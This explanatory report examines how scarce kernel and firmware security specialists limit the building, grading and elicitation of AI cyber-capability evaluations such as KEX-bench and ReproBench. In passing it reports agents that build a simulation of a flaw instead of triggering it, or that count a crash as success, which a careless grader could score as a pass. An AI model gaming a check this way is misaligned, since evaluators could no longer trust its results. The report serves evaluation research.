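# How a shortage of low-level systems specialists affects which AI cyber risks are tested

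## Low-level systems and how AI models are tested for hacking ability

Low-level systems are the parts of a computer beneath its ordinary programs: the operating-system kernel and its drivers, the firmware, and the hardware. AI developers and outside researchers test whether AI models can break into these systems because an attacker who controls a low layer can often get around the protections in the layers above it. Building and judging these tests takes specialists, meaning people who can find, confirm and judge security flaws in one kind of low-level system without help. If specialists are scarce, some AI risks may be poorly tested because nobody is available to write the tests.

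### The layers of a home router

Even a cheap home router is a small computer with all the layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, which includes a main chip, memory and a Wi-Fi radio. Designers describe the chip's logic in a code-like form at the register-transfer level (RTL), and the factory makes the chip from that description. Nobody can change the circuits after the chip leaves the factory, so an error in the RTL stays in every chip sold, and software has to work around it.

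Firmware is the software built into a device that starts it and controls its parts. It is stored in memory that keeps its contents when the power is off. According to NIST, the US standards agency, firmware is often permanent, and a device may get few or no updates in its lifetime.

OpenWrt, a project that maintains a free Linux system for routers, publishes the storage layout of one model, the TP-Link WR1043ND. Its storage chip holds 8,192 KiB, about eight megabytes. A 128 KiB section contains the bootloader, the small program that prepares the hardware, copies the kernel into working memory and starts it. The bootloader then stops running, according to OpenWrt's *The Bootloader*. The kernel, the core of the operating system, takes up 1,280 KiB. It divides the processor, memory and attached devices among the other programs and keeps each program out of the others' data. Drivers, which are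 usually inside the kernel, are pieces of code that each operate one kind of device, such as the Wi-Fi radio. Another 6,720 KiB hold files, including the ordinary programs (the settings page, the login service) and the owner's configuration.

The last 64 KiB hold calibration data for the radio. The Wi-Fi driver will not start if this data is missing or corrupt, so copying the software alone does not produce a working router. Router makers also tend to ship the kernel, drivers and programs in a single file and call all of it firmware, so the boundary between kernel and firmware is less clear than on a laptop.

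Each layer relies on the one below it without verifying it. When a program asks to read another user's file, the kernel checks whether the program has permission, but code that has taken over the kernel can skip that check. The kernel depends on the hardware in the same way. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, assumes that the processor, the memory unit and other hardware behave according to specification. When the hardware fails to keep programs apart, the kernel developers usually add "best-effort" measures, which they don't guarantee will work.

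CISA's *ED 25-03* (2025), an emergency directive from the US cybersecurity agency, described a campaign against Cisco firewalls, which guard the edge of an office network. Attackers broke into the devices and altered their read-only memory so that their access survived both reboots and system upgrades. The malicious code started before the operating system, so the usual clean-up came too late to remove it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In April 2026 a second hiding place came to light, in the base operating system underneath the firewall software. Cisco (2026) relayed CISA's finding that this foothold also survived an upgrade to the releases that had fixed the original flaws, so installing every available fix could still leave the intruder in place.

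### Flaws, exploits and fixes

A bug is an error that can put a program into a state its developers did not intend. It becomes a vulnerability when an attacker can use that state. An exploit is the program or input an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability. A proof of concept demonstrates that the flaw is real, but it may only crash the target without giving the attacker control. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the developers have a fix, usually because the developers do not know about it yet.

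A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a bug is. The kernel sits so deep in the system that almost any bug in it might be exploitable, and often nobody can tell at the time of the fix. The Linux team therefore assigns a number to any bug fix that might matter for security, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, so the total is large.

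A recent router flaw shows how long a vulnerability can remain in devices after a vendor writes a fix. *One Parser, Two Bugs, Many Routers* (Kaiser, 2026) reports a vulnerability in Broadcom's proprietary Wi-Fi code that Kaiser found with the help of AI agents. The flaw had been in the code since at least 2010. An attacker within radio range can exploit it without a password, and it affects millions of devices from dozens of vendors. According to *A 16-year-old bug could be putting millions of routers at risk* (Amir, 2026), Broadcom says it fixed the problem in 2018, though the fix never reached the routers. Kaiser calls the 2018 patch both silent and incomplete. He expects that the older affected platforms will never be repaired, and he calls such a flaw a "forever day".

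### Why skill in one layer does not carry over to another

Someone who is good at finding security flaws in websites needs new skills to find them in routers, and a kernel expert may struggle to analyze a chip design. One obstacle is that makers of embedded devices (computers built into a product for one purpose) rarely publish their source code, the human-readable form of a program, whereas anyone can read the Linux kernel's. The analyst therefore has to work backwards from machine code, and often lacks the tools to rebuild and modify the software.

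Another obstacle is that low-level software depends on particular hardware. To test firmware at scale, researchers try to run it on an ordinary computer that imitates the device. *FirmCure* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100 images of Linux-based firmware (an image is a complete copy of a device's software) and found that these attempts failed in many different ways. A TRENDnet router's start-up script hung because it needed hardware settings that the imitation lacked. A Totolink router's web server looked for its configuration in the wrong folder, and a TP-Link camera waited indefinitely for a file that never appeared. Each problem is easy to fix once someone has found the cause, but existing tools handle only the causes their designers had already encountered. FirmCure uses AI agents to diagnose the failures, and it got network services responding on 19 of 21 images.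 The sample is small, but the result suggests that AI can take over part of this expert work.

Devices built around microcontrollers, the very small chips in sensors and appliances, are harder still. Li, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SoK*, collected 4,571 microcontroller firmware samples and tried to fuzz them, which means feeding them masses of malformed input and watching for failures. Existing tools could handle only 1,580 samples, or 34.5%, even counting those that just one tool could handle. The tests that ran reached about 10% of the code on average and produced many false alarms for someone to sort through.

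Some flaws cause no visible crash. In *What You Corrupt Is Not What You Crash*, Muench, Stijohann and colleagues (2018) planted the same five types of memory error in two widely used software libraries and triggered them on four machines, which gave ten outcomes per machine.

| Machine | Crashed or rebooted at once | Hung, or crashed later | Kept running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Linux system (the baseline) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
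| Linksys home router | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Foscam network camera | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Bare development board | 0 | 3 | 7 |

On the board, the device kept running after seven of the ten errors, sometimes with wrong results and sometimes with no outward sign. A tester who relied on crashes to find errors, as with desktop software, would have missed all seven. Muench and colleagues ran the firmware in an emulator and added checks that monitored its memory from outside. These checks caught every corruption in their fuzzing trials, but someone has to get the emulator working first.

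Even within a single layer, specialists have different expertise. The Linux project leaves disputes over a CVE to the maintainers of the affected part of the kernel, reasoning that only people with "intimate knowledge of the subsystem" can judge the report. That knowledge includes the project's own rules. For example, a kernel bug that appears only when someone plugs in a fake USB device normally counts as an ordinary bug, not a vulnerability.

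### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused. Its tasks and definition of success are fixed in advance, so testers can repeat it and compare models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes several formats, including question sets, "capture the flag" exercises in which the model must break into a prepared target, simulated networks of many machines, and controlled trials that measure how much a model helps human participants.

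In red teaming, people or AI systems look for harmful abilities or weaknesses in a model by probing wherever seems promising, without a fixed list of tasks. This can reveal things no one thought to put in a test, but the results depend heavily on who did the probing and are hard to compare between exercises.

Developers use both kinds of evidence to decide how to release a model, and most set thresholds beforehand. The thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum has collected mostly concern two risks, that a model will let people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks or that it will carry out whole attacks by itself. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, covers a model that automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". If the evidence suggests that a model has crossed a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to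 refuse certain requests and monitoring how customers use it. The developer may also release the model in stages, beginning with vetted security professionals, or hold it back.

None of the collected thresholds specifies a kind of system, so whoever designs the evaluation has to decide whether, for example, a router's bootloader is "operationally relevant".

### One test from start to finish

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe a procedure used at Google DeepMind to design tests around threats. They drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, picked seven typical attack sequences, and identified the steps in each that take human attackers the most time, effort or knowledge. They aimed their 50 test challenges at these bottlenecks because cheap AI help would change the most there.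 The method needs someone who knows how hard each step is for a human, which for kernels or firmware means a specialist.

*Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) focuses on one such step, turning a known kernel bug into precise control over the kernel. Its benchmark, KEX-bench, has 45 tasks based on 40 published vulnerabilities, half in Linux and half in Windows.

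The tasks were built by hand. Each one needs a vulnerable kernel that behaves the same way every time, a specific effect for the model to achieve, and a check that can distinguish this effect from a crash. Choosing the effect requires a sense of what a given bug makes easy or hard. Jang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could do this stage, using Claude Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic has since surpassed. They gave the agent complete working exploits for a set of Linux bugs from which human experts had already built 20 task entries. The agent reproduced 9 of the 20 and created 7 other valid ones. When it failed, it had often settled early on a poor choice of effect or treated a crash as success. The agent was useful as an assistant, but it could not yet replace an expert who knows which tasks are worth building.

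A kernel is fairly easy to set up as a test target. Each attempt runs in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that the testers can reset to a clean state. The Windows tasks use a second virtual machine to inspect the first, since a crashed system can't be inspected from within. An equivalent test on router firmware would need either a working imitation of the device or a set of real routers, and a real device can take minutes to restart after each attempt. A specialist would have to get the firmware running and notice any differences between the imitation and the real device that would invalidate the result.

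The next step is elicitation, which means giving the model the tools, instructions and attempts it needs to show its full ability. In KEX-bench, the model could compile and run its code, use a debugger, and search the kernel source or, for Windows, a reconstruction of it, but it had no web access. It could make 200 tool calls on a Linux task and 300 on a Windows one, and it tried each task both with and without a proof of concept to start from. Limits like these can hide a model's ability. Of the 187 failed Windows runs that had a proof of concept, 29 had used at least 90% of their tool calls, and some of those might have succeeded with more. A specialist can choose sensible tools and read the logs afterwards to see whether the model was stuck or the set-up was broken.

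KEX-bench uses an automatic verifier, a program that decides without human judgement whether the model solved the task. For some tasks, the verifier puts fresh random values in kernel memory, and the model must read or change them to pass. It can't pass just by claiming success or causing a crash. Specialist work was needed beforehand to write the verifier and test whether it could be fooled. The Linux checks gave the right answer in all 324 trial runs, which included deliberate attempts to cheat. A verifier is much harder to write when a flaw leaves no outward sign, as on the bare board, and an expert may have to judge each answer.

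Verifiers can't help interpret the score. Jang and colleagues warn against attributing the difference between their Linux and Windows scores to the systems themselves, because the tools, call limits and access to source code also differed. Their tasks also stop short of a full break-in. A release decision therefore needs an estimate of how hard the remaining steps would be for a real attacker, who isn't told which bug to target and may face defenders that the test left out. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to weigh several evaluations together, but it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

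## How scarce the specialists are

Tests like KEX-bench take up specialists' time at nearly every stage, but the main workforce surveys don't count the people who could do this work. Anyone estimating how scarce they are has to combine headcounts, prices and waiting times, which can conflict.

A headcount alone can't show whether there are too few specialists, because that depends on how much work there is. The price of a specialist's time, or of something a specialist produces, such as a newly found vulnerability, may be high because sellers are few or because eager buyers are many. Waiting time, which is how long a job sits before someone qualified finishes it, comes closest to showing a shortage, although a hard job takes a long time even when there are plenty of specialists.

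### What the workforce surveys count

ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals, surveys the field every year. *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) reports on its online survey of 16,029 people responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces, conducted in July and August 2025. Of these respondents, 59% said their teams had critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% a year earlier. AI ranked first among the skills needed, followed by cloud security and risk assessment. Neither the text nor the list of job roles has a category for firmware, kernel or hardware security. The sample also isn't well suited to finding such specialists, because about 62% of respondents mainly protect their own organization's network and only 4% work in companies that develop hardware or software.

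ISC2 also used to publish a worldwide "workforce gap", the difference between the number of cybersecurity workers respondents said their organizations needed and the number already working. In 2024 it estimated that the world needed 10.2 million of these workers in total, according to ASIS International, an association of security managers. Respondents could say they needed people their employers had no money to hire, so the gap included more than open jobs. ISC2 stopped publishing it in 2025 because respondents now consider a lack of skills a bigger problem than a lack of people.

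The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) defines the gap more narrowly, as the yearly shortfall in people entering the profession. It puts the gap at 3,800 people and the workforce at about 143,000, based on telephone surveys, job advertisements and education records, mostly from 2024 or earlier. About 30% of businesses lacked advanced skills, which include forensic analysis, interpreting malicious code and penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system). The summary gives no separate figure for interpreting malicious code, which overlaps with firmware analysis because both often involve reading machine code.

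Other sources don't fill this gap. An article on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform repeats ISC2's numbers, so it isn't an independent European count. The SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,000 people, in which 60% of organizations said their teams lacked the right skills. SANS sells training, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

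None of these figures shows that kernel or firmware specialists are in short supply. The UK's shortfall of 3,800 people might include hundreds of firmware analysts or none. The total could even shrink while the shortage in a small specialty got worse, because a surplus of cloud security staff doesn't help a team that needs someone to reverse-engineer a bootloader.

### Maintainers of the Linux kernel

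The Linux kernel is the best-documented case because its developers work in public, mostly by email. A file called MAINTAINERS lists who is responsible for each subsystem, which can be as large as memory management or as small as the driver for one network card. Maintainers decide which proposed changes, called patches, to accept. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) counted 1,142 maintainers for version 4.8. Many more people write code. Corbet (2026), in *Development statistics for 6.19*, reports a record 2,141 developers for that version, including 333 first-time contributors. Neither number is a count of security specialists, because a maintainer knows a subsystem's code well but may never have written an exploit.

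Corbet (2021), in *MAINTAINERS truth and fiction*, compared the file with the record of who had done the work. Of 2,280 subsystems, 367 (16%) had no maintainer or one who had never appeared in the project's history, but many of these cover hardware that hardly anyone still uses, such as floppy drives on Arm computers. Corbet then looked for subsystems that had received at least 50 changes in the past year and had no listed maintainer active in the last six months. After he removed those where somebody was clearly doing the job under another name or address, 17 remained, and a reader pointed out that one of these was active too. The list still included important code, such as /proc, which programs use to get information about the running system and which Corbet says everybody depends on.

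A blogger's count from August 2025 suggests that the problem has grown. Lunduke (2025), in *Number of Orphaned Linux Kernel Modules Doubles in 2 Years*, found 138 entries with the status "Orphan", up from 75 two years earlier. Roughly 2,496 entries had an active maintainer. Layoffs at Intel caused the latest increase in orphaned entries.

The orphaned status can mislead, however. In April 2026, the Linux kernel's change log recorded that developer Qingfang Deng had marked the driver for PPP over Ethernet as orphaned. Many home routers use this protocol to connect to the internet provider. Less than two weeks later, in *netdev development stats for 7.1*, Kicinski (2026), a maintainer of the kernel's networking code, named Deng among that code's most active authors, for work on PPP.

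Neither count shows how many subsystems depend on exactly one active person, though those are the ones a single departure would damage most. In one example from Corbet's 2021 article, Wolfram Sang maintained the core code for I2C, a simple connection between chips inside a device, and looked after its many drivers in whatever time he had left, though he had long wanted help with them.

The kernel as a whole looks less dependent on a few people. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016) estimated how many key developers a project would have to lose before it was in serious trouble. The estimate for Linux was 57, the highest of any project studied, compared with one or two for about two thirds of the projects. But expertise differs between subsystems, so the figure for the whole kernel is a poor guide to any one part.

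### How concentrated review is

Someone who understands the subsystem is supposed to review each kernel patch before it goes in. In *Learning From Developers*, Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) sampled 228 email threads from 2024 about the kernel's memory-management code. The threads contained 1,633 patches, of which 53.2% received no review. A single maintainer wrote 13.7% of the replies. About 70% of threads got a first reply within five hours. Lin and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is a "lack of experts". One possible reason they give is that most developers don't feel confident reviewing complex patches outside their own area. The true share of unreviewed patches may be lower than 53.2%, since patches often arrive in a series and a reply to one can cover several.

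The networking code shows why a headcount can be a bad guide to how scarce specialists are. In the cycle for version 7.1, 874 people took part on the mailing list, 12% more than for version 6.18. Yet the share of changes reviewed by someone from a different company than the author fell to 42.9%, the lowest Kicinski has recorded. Many of the new people were beginners, who need a lot of help, so at first they add to the work of the few experts. On Kicinski's list of the 15 most active reviewers, he and the other top reviewer covered about as many changes as the remaining 13 combined.

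Such concentration is common in software and doesn't prove that there is a shortage. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) found that the top 20% of reviewers did 80% of the reviews in the projects it examined, and that a program for suggesting reviewers could spread the work more evenly without sending patches to less expert people. Some of the load on top reviewers may therefore come from developers habitually returning to whoever reviewed their last patch. Spreading reviews this way is less certain to work in the kernel, because the study's detailed example was the Rust programming language, and few people may know a given driver.

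### How long the work waits

In *SoK: From Crash to Patch*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) studied 6,946 kernel bugs that syzbot, Google's automatic fuzzing system, had found and developers had since fixed. The median time from first crash to fix was 35 days, and 13% took more than a year. Medians for individual subsystems ranged from 6 days for io_uring, which handles input and output requests, to 212 days for BPF, which runs small programs inside the kernel.

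In the 3,371 cases with a complete timeline, about half the delay came before anyone had posted a patch. A lack of experts would lengthen this stage, but so would bugs that are hard to understand. Another 35% came after the fix was in the kernel, while syzbot confirmed that the bug was gone, and more specialists would not have shortened that stage. A small team also does not always mean a long wait. BPF fixes have to meet an unusually strict safety standard, whereas the fastest subsystems tend to have self-contained fixes or one responsive maintainer. Bai and colleagues say that their data show where the delay occurs but do not isolate its cause.

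The yearly median wait has stayed at roughly three weeks since 2019, although the figures for recent years leave out slow bugs that are still unfixed. Hiring more maintainers might help less than expected. Bai and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that adding maintainers to a subsystem produced less than proportional gains.

Hiring specialists also takes time. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, examined how the US government could bring in outside AI security experts during a crisis. It found that even the expedited routes routinely take three to six months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive material can take from six months to over a year. Much of this delay is administrative, so a government evaluator could wait half a year for a firmware specialist who was available immediately.

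### What vulnerabilities cost

Some prices are public because companies pay bounties to people who report flaws in their products. Google's kernelCTF program pays for exploits against the Linux kernel, with a listed maximum of $133,337 per submission (Google, 2023). Older Google rules for kernel versions 5.10 and 5.15 offered $21,000 for an exploit on one type of target, or half that if it relied on either of two particular kernel features.

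Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million* reports that Google revised its phone and browser bounties in 2026. The highest reward is for taking over a Pixel phone, including its Titan M2 security chip, without the owner doing anything.

| What the buyer gets | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel exploit (kernelCTF maximum) | $133,337 | 2023 |
| Full takeover of a Pixel phone and its security chip, surviving a restart | up to $1.5 million | 2026 |
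| The same, but not surviving a restart | up to $750,000 | 2026 |
| Full attack through the Chrome browser, before bonuses | up to $250,000 | 2026 |
| One zero-day for an AI evaluation (a tester's estimate) | $50,000 to $100,000 | 2026 |

Google also gave lower priority to Linux kernel flaws in the components it maintains, unless the finder proves they are exploitable on Android or a Google device. It said it was favoring categories "more challenging for automated AI tooling to find". Payments for single bugs may fall, but Google expects to pay out more in total than its record $17.1 million in 2025, according to SecurityWeek. This suggests that AI has lowered the price of some kinds of bug report, while a complete attack on a well-protected device is still worth a lot. How far prices will move is unclear. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) calls the future of the offensive security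 market one of the field's most hotly debated topics, amid stories of a glut of vulnerabilities found by AI. d'Antoine writes for Margin Research, a security firm with a stake in that market.

The last price in the table comes from Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI models. In July 2026 he told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. He said that to build it responsibly, his team would have to buy information about zero-days at $50,000 to $100,000 each. At those prices, replacing KEX-bench's 40 published vulnerabilities with zero-days would cost $2 million to $4 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks. Canal's estimate is for zero-days in general, and he did not give a separate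 price for kernel or firmware zero-days.

These prices aren't a direct measure of how many specialists there are, because they also depend on demand from attackers. Canal said he would be competing with the Russian and North Korean governments, which bid prices up. A government that wants to spy on phones pays for access to its targets and for the seller's silence. If a specialist would need a month to find either of two flaws, the one in a popular phone will sell for far more than the one in an obscure industrial controller. The controller flaw could be cheap even if only five people could find it, because few buyers want it.

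One AI company dismissed Canal's concern, telling him that its model could find new vulnerabilities by itself using the open internet. That could save the price of buying them, but someone would still have to confirm that the flaws were real and judge how serious they were.

### Is it a shortage or a pay problem?

Employers sometimes complain of a shortage when they can't fill a job at the salary they are offering. Much of the evidence on cybersecurity as a whole fits this explanation. In the ISC2 survey, 30% of respondents said they had skills needs because they couldn't find the right people, but 29% said it was because they lacked the budget to hire enough of them, and 10% because they could find the people but not afford them. Hiring freezes had affected 39% of organizations, and 24% had laid off security staff.

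Job advertisements are also falling. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 US postings in the first nine months of the year, 26.4% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, calls this a four-year low. In the UK, postings for core security jobs fell by 33% in 2024, and the share open to people with less than a year's experience dropped from 25% in 2022 to 17% in 2024. Postings measure demand imperfectly, since an employer who has given up on finding a specialist may stop advertising. Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with a general shortage of people.

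The kernel evidence is mixed. The Intel layoffs support the objection, because the company had people who knew those drivers and stopped paying them. But the complaints about review come from the reviewers, and anyone can count the unanswered patches. Whoever submits a patch also doesn't pay the person who checks it, so money doesn't reach this work in the usual way. A company can hire an expert away from another employer within months by offering more money, but that doesn't increase the number of experts, and training a new one takes much longer.

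If pay is the main obstacle, small outside evaluators will often have much more trouble hiring firmware specialists than large AI developers, which can outbid most employers.

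## The argument that a shortage of specialists steers testing

An evaluator who can't hire a firmware specialist still has to test the next AI model, and may do it with whatever tasks the existing staff can build. If many evaluators are in this position, the shortage affects which risks anyone measures. The argument has six premises:

1. Some tests need hours of work from specialists.
2. Those hours cost more for low-level systems, because each task takes more of them or the people charge more.
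3. Evaluators have fixed budgets and deadlines.
4. They therefore favor targets that are cheap to build and grade.
5. Low-level risks therefore get fewer and weaker tests.
6. People deciding whether to release a model may read a missing or weak test as evidence of safety.

Even if the claims about cost are true, the rest doesn't follow automatically, because an evaluator can choose to pay for expensive tests.

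### The cost of building a task

*CVE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents attack web applications, gives a rare figure for the human work involved. Setting up one vulnerable application and reproducing the exploit typically took 5 to 24 person-hours. This is difficult partly because the original bug reports are often unclear or incomplete. According to *BountyBench* (2025), a company that receives such a report may exchange messages with the finder for weeks or months before confirming the flaw.

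For ordinary software, AI has since cut this work sharply. In *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI agents rebuilt 215 tasks that security experts had already made by hand, taking 48 minutes per task on average. 95% of the agents' fixes worked in the experts' versions. On 454 newer vulnerabilities, 66.2% of the agents' tasks passed a manual check, so people were still needed to find the roughly one-third that failed. *SecProbe* (2026) puts the model cost of generating one security task from a whole code repository at about $0.64.

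Testing firmware still takes a lot of expert time, because confirming a suspected flaw remains largely manual work, according to He, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *ReproBench*. They gave AI agents only a CVE number and asked them to find the firmware, unpack it, start it and trigger the flaw. Only 8 of 150 pairings of a model with a vulnerability earned near-full marks for triggering the flaw. In 45.3% of runs, the agents built a simulation of the flaw instead, which a careless grader could have counted as success. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may do better.

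Automation has so far mostly lowered costs for targets that were already cheap. When Luo and colleagues chose vulnerabilities for their agents, they marked down those that required special hardware or proprietary software, and gave firmware in connected devices as an example. The cost gap between web and firmware tasks has therefore probably grown.

The Linux kernel is an exception to the second premise. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller et al., 2026) has 193 kernel tasks, more than it has for Google's V8 browser engine. Two public archives made this possible. Google's kernelCTF program supplied vulnerabilities with working exploits and detailed explanations, and syzbot supplied high-severity bugs. Specialists had already done much of the work, and Google had paid for it. He et al. had no such archive for firmware and collected their cases from vendor notices, exploit databases and blogs.

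Low-level tests are thus expensive where no verified examples are available. The archives that hold such examples also have gaps. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) notes that OSS-Fuzz, Google's automatic testing service for open-source software, mainly yields memory errors in C and C++ programs. An evaluator who relies on it will get many tests for memory errors and few for other flaws.

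### Whether specialist time is the limit

Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they sometimes had days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to have, and that they often shared one connection with a cap on usage. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, gave no formal assessment of that model because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. The longest recent period was for GPT-5, which the evaluator METR received four weeks before release. Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The listed periods may not be typical, because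 many developers don't disclose how long testing lasted.

Testers can build firmware tasks in advance and reuse them, so a short testing period is a bigger problem when a specialist has to adapt the tools to a new model or work out from the logs why the model failed.

Computing costs can also be the limit on testing. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, estimates that one full run costs from about $285 to $30,581, depending on the model, with the most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, costing the most. In SecProbe, generating 353 tasks would cost about $226 in model usage, while running nine models on them in two set-ups would cost about $5,000. Hiring more specialists would hardly help with testing on tasks like these.

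The balance between specialist and computing costs is different for firmware. If a specialist charged $150 an hour and needed 40 hours for a task (both numbers are invented), the task would cost $6,000 to build. The tasks GPT-6 Astra failed in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 cost an average of $664 each to run, so about nine failed runs at that price would match the cost of building the task. Specialist time would be the main expense at first, but computing would overtake it if evaluators reused the task for many models.

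The EU code requires developers to have qualified outsiders assess their models, but waives this if they can't secure any after reasonable efforts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The waiver covers evaluators of every kind, so it isn't evidence of a shortage of firmware specialists in particular.

### Dividing 400 hours

If an evaluator has 400 specialist hours, and a web task takes 5 hours to build while a firmware task takes 40, the evaluator could build either 80 web tasks or 10 firmware tasks. Splitting the hours evenly would produce 40 web tasks and 5 firmware tasks. The 5-hour figure is the low end of the CVE-Bench range, and the 400-hour and 40-hour figures are invented for illustration.

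An evaluator gives up eight web tasks for each firmware task they build. Evaluators who want a large benchmark, or one that can rank many models precisely, will therefore choose web tasks. But the fortieth web task adds much less information than the fifth firmware task, so those who want to avoid a blind spot may build some firmware tasks instead.

The published selection rules are consistent with the idea that evaluators favor targets that are easy to test. CVE-Bench included only free, open-source web applications, and left out flaws tied to one platform and flaws its team couldn't reproduce. The Frontier Model Forum says developers choose their assessments partly according to resource constraints, and describes automatically graded tests as scalable and efficient. But CVE-Bench gives transparency and reproducibility as reasons for its rules, and an evaluator with plenty of specialists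 might want those too.

Choosing a cheap test can also be good judgement. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) weighs what an evaluation reveals against the burden of running it. One of its examples, HonestCyberEval, gives the model code with an artificially inserted flaw. This task is much easier than finding a flaw in a real system, so if a model fails it, evaluators can infer for little money that the model would probably fail the harder task too. The inference works only if both tasks require the same skills. Failing to exploit a flaw in web code, for example, would be weak evidence that a model couldn't exploit one in firmware.

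If AI cut the time to build a web task to one hour, the evaluator could build the same 40 web tasks in 40 hours and use the remaining 360 for nine firmware tasks. Or it could keep the even split of hours and build 200 web tasks. Automation could improve firmware testing even if firmware tasks took just as long to build, but only if evaluators spent the saved hours on it.

### What a score of zero can rule out

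If a model fails all five firmware tasks, it might be unable to break into any firmware, or it might be able to break into a sizable share of devices and have failed these five by chance.

If the model's true success rate is *p*, its chance of failing *n* tasks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

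*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The bound is about 45% for five tasks and about 14% for 20. A model that fails all five tasks might therefore still be able to break into more than four in ten such devices. The table applies the formula to different ways of spending the 400 hypothetical hours, assuming the model fails every task.

| Hours on web / firmware | Web tasks | Firmware tasks | Upper bound, web | Upper bound, firmware |
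|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 0 | 80 | 0 | 4% | no information |
| 200 / 200 | 40 | 5 | 7% | 45% |
| 40 / 360 | 8 | 9 | 31% | 28% |
| 0 / 400 | 0 | 10 | no information | 26% |

Spending the whole budget on firmware wouldn't bring the firmware bound down to 14%, because that would take 20 tasks and 800 hours. But the first few firmware tasks lower the bound a lot. Moving 40 hours from web to firmware, starting from the even split, lowers the firmware bound from 45% to 39% and raises the web bound only from 7% to 9%.

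The formula assumes that the tasks are independent and representative of the systems people care about. Five tasks on routers from one manufacturer may all fail for the same reason, and would then provide little more information than one task. Some of the Linux tasks in KEX-bench share a vulnerability, so they aren't fully independent either. Firmware tasks are harder to make representative. He and colleagues could use a vulnerability only if they could obtain the affected firmware and enough public information about the flaw, and a model's success rate on those vulnerabilities may differ from its success rate on obscure devices.

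Repeated attempts at the same tasks don't increase the number of tasks in the sample. Rodriguez and colleagues made 1,270 attempts in total on their 50 challenges with an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed. It solved none of the 12 hardest. If those 12 are treated as a random sample of hard challenges, the upper bound on the share the model could solve is 22%, however many times it tried each one. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model lacked the skills for real-world operations, but their evidence also included the medium challenges, of which it solved only 4 of 28.

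### Why weak elicitation is a separate problem

Running more tasks reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct for poor tools. Suppose a model could break into 40% of a certain kind of device if it had a suitable debugger and a working hardware emulator, but with the tester's poor set-up it breaks into only 10%. A test with 1,000 tasks would give a result very close to 10%, which would still understate the model's ability by a factor of four.

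The same fault undermines the upper bound. Zero successes out of 20 limits the success rate to about 14% *in that set-up*. If the model succeeds only a quarter as often there as it would with good tools, its rate with good tools could be as high as 56%. Estimating that difference requires someone who knows what good tools for that system look like.

The effect can be large. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which models attacked simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, and OpenAI says evaluators should report such a score as a lower bound. The number of attempts also matters. Jang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through their 25 Linux tasks five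 more times, giving it a proof of concept each time. It solved between 8 and 13 tasks in each run but 21 at least once, so a single run would have missed much of what a patient attacker could get from it.

The EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) treats the two problems separately. It lists large enough samples and statistical power among the signs of a valid evaluation and has a separate entry for elicitation.

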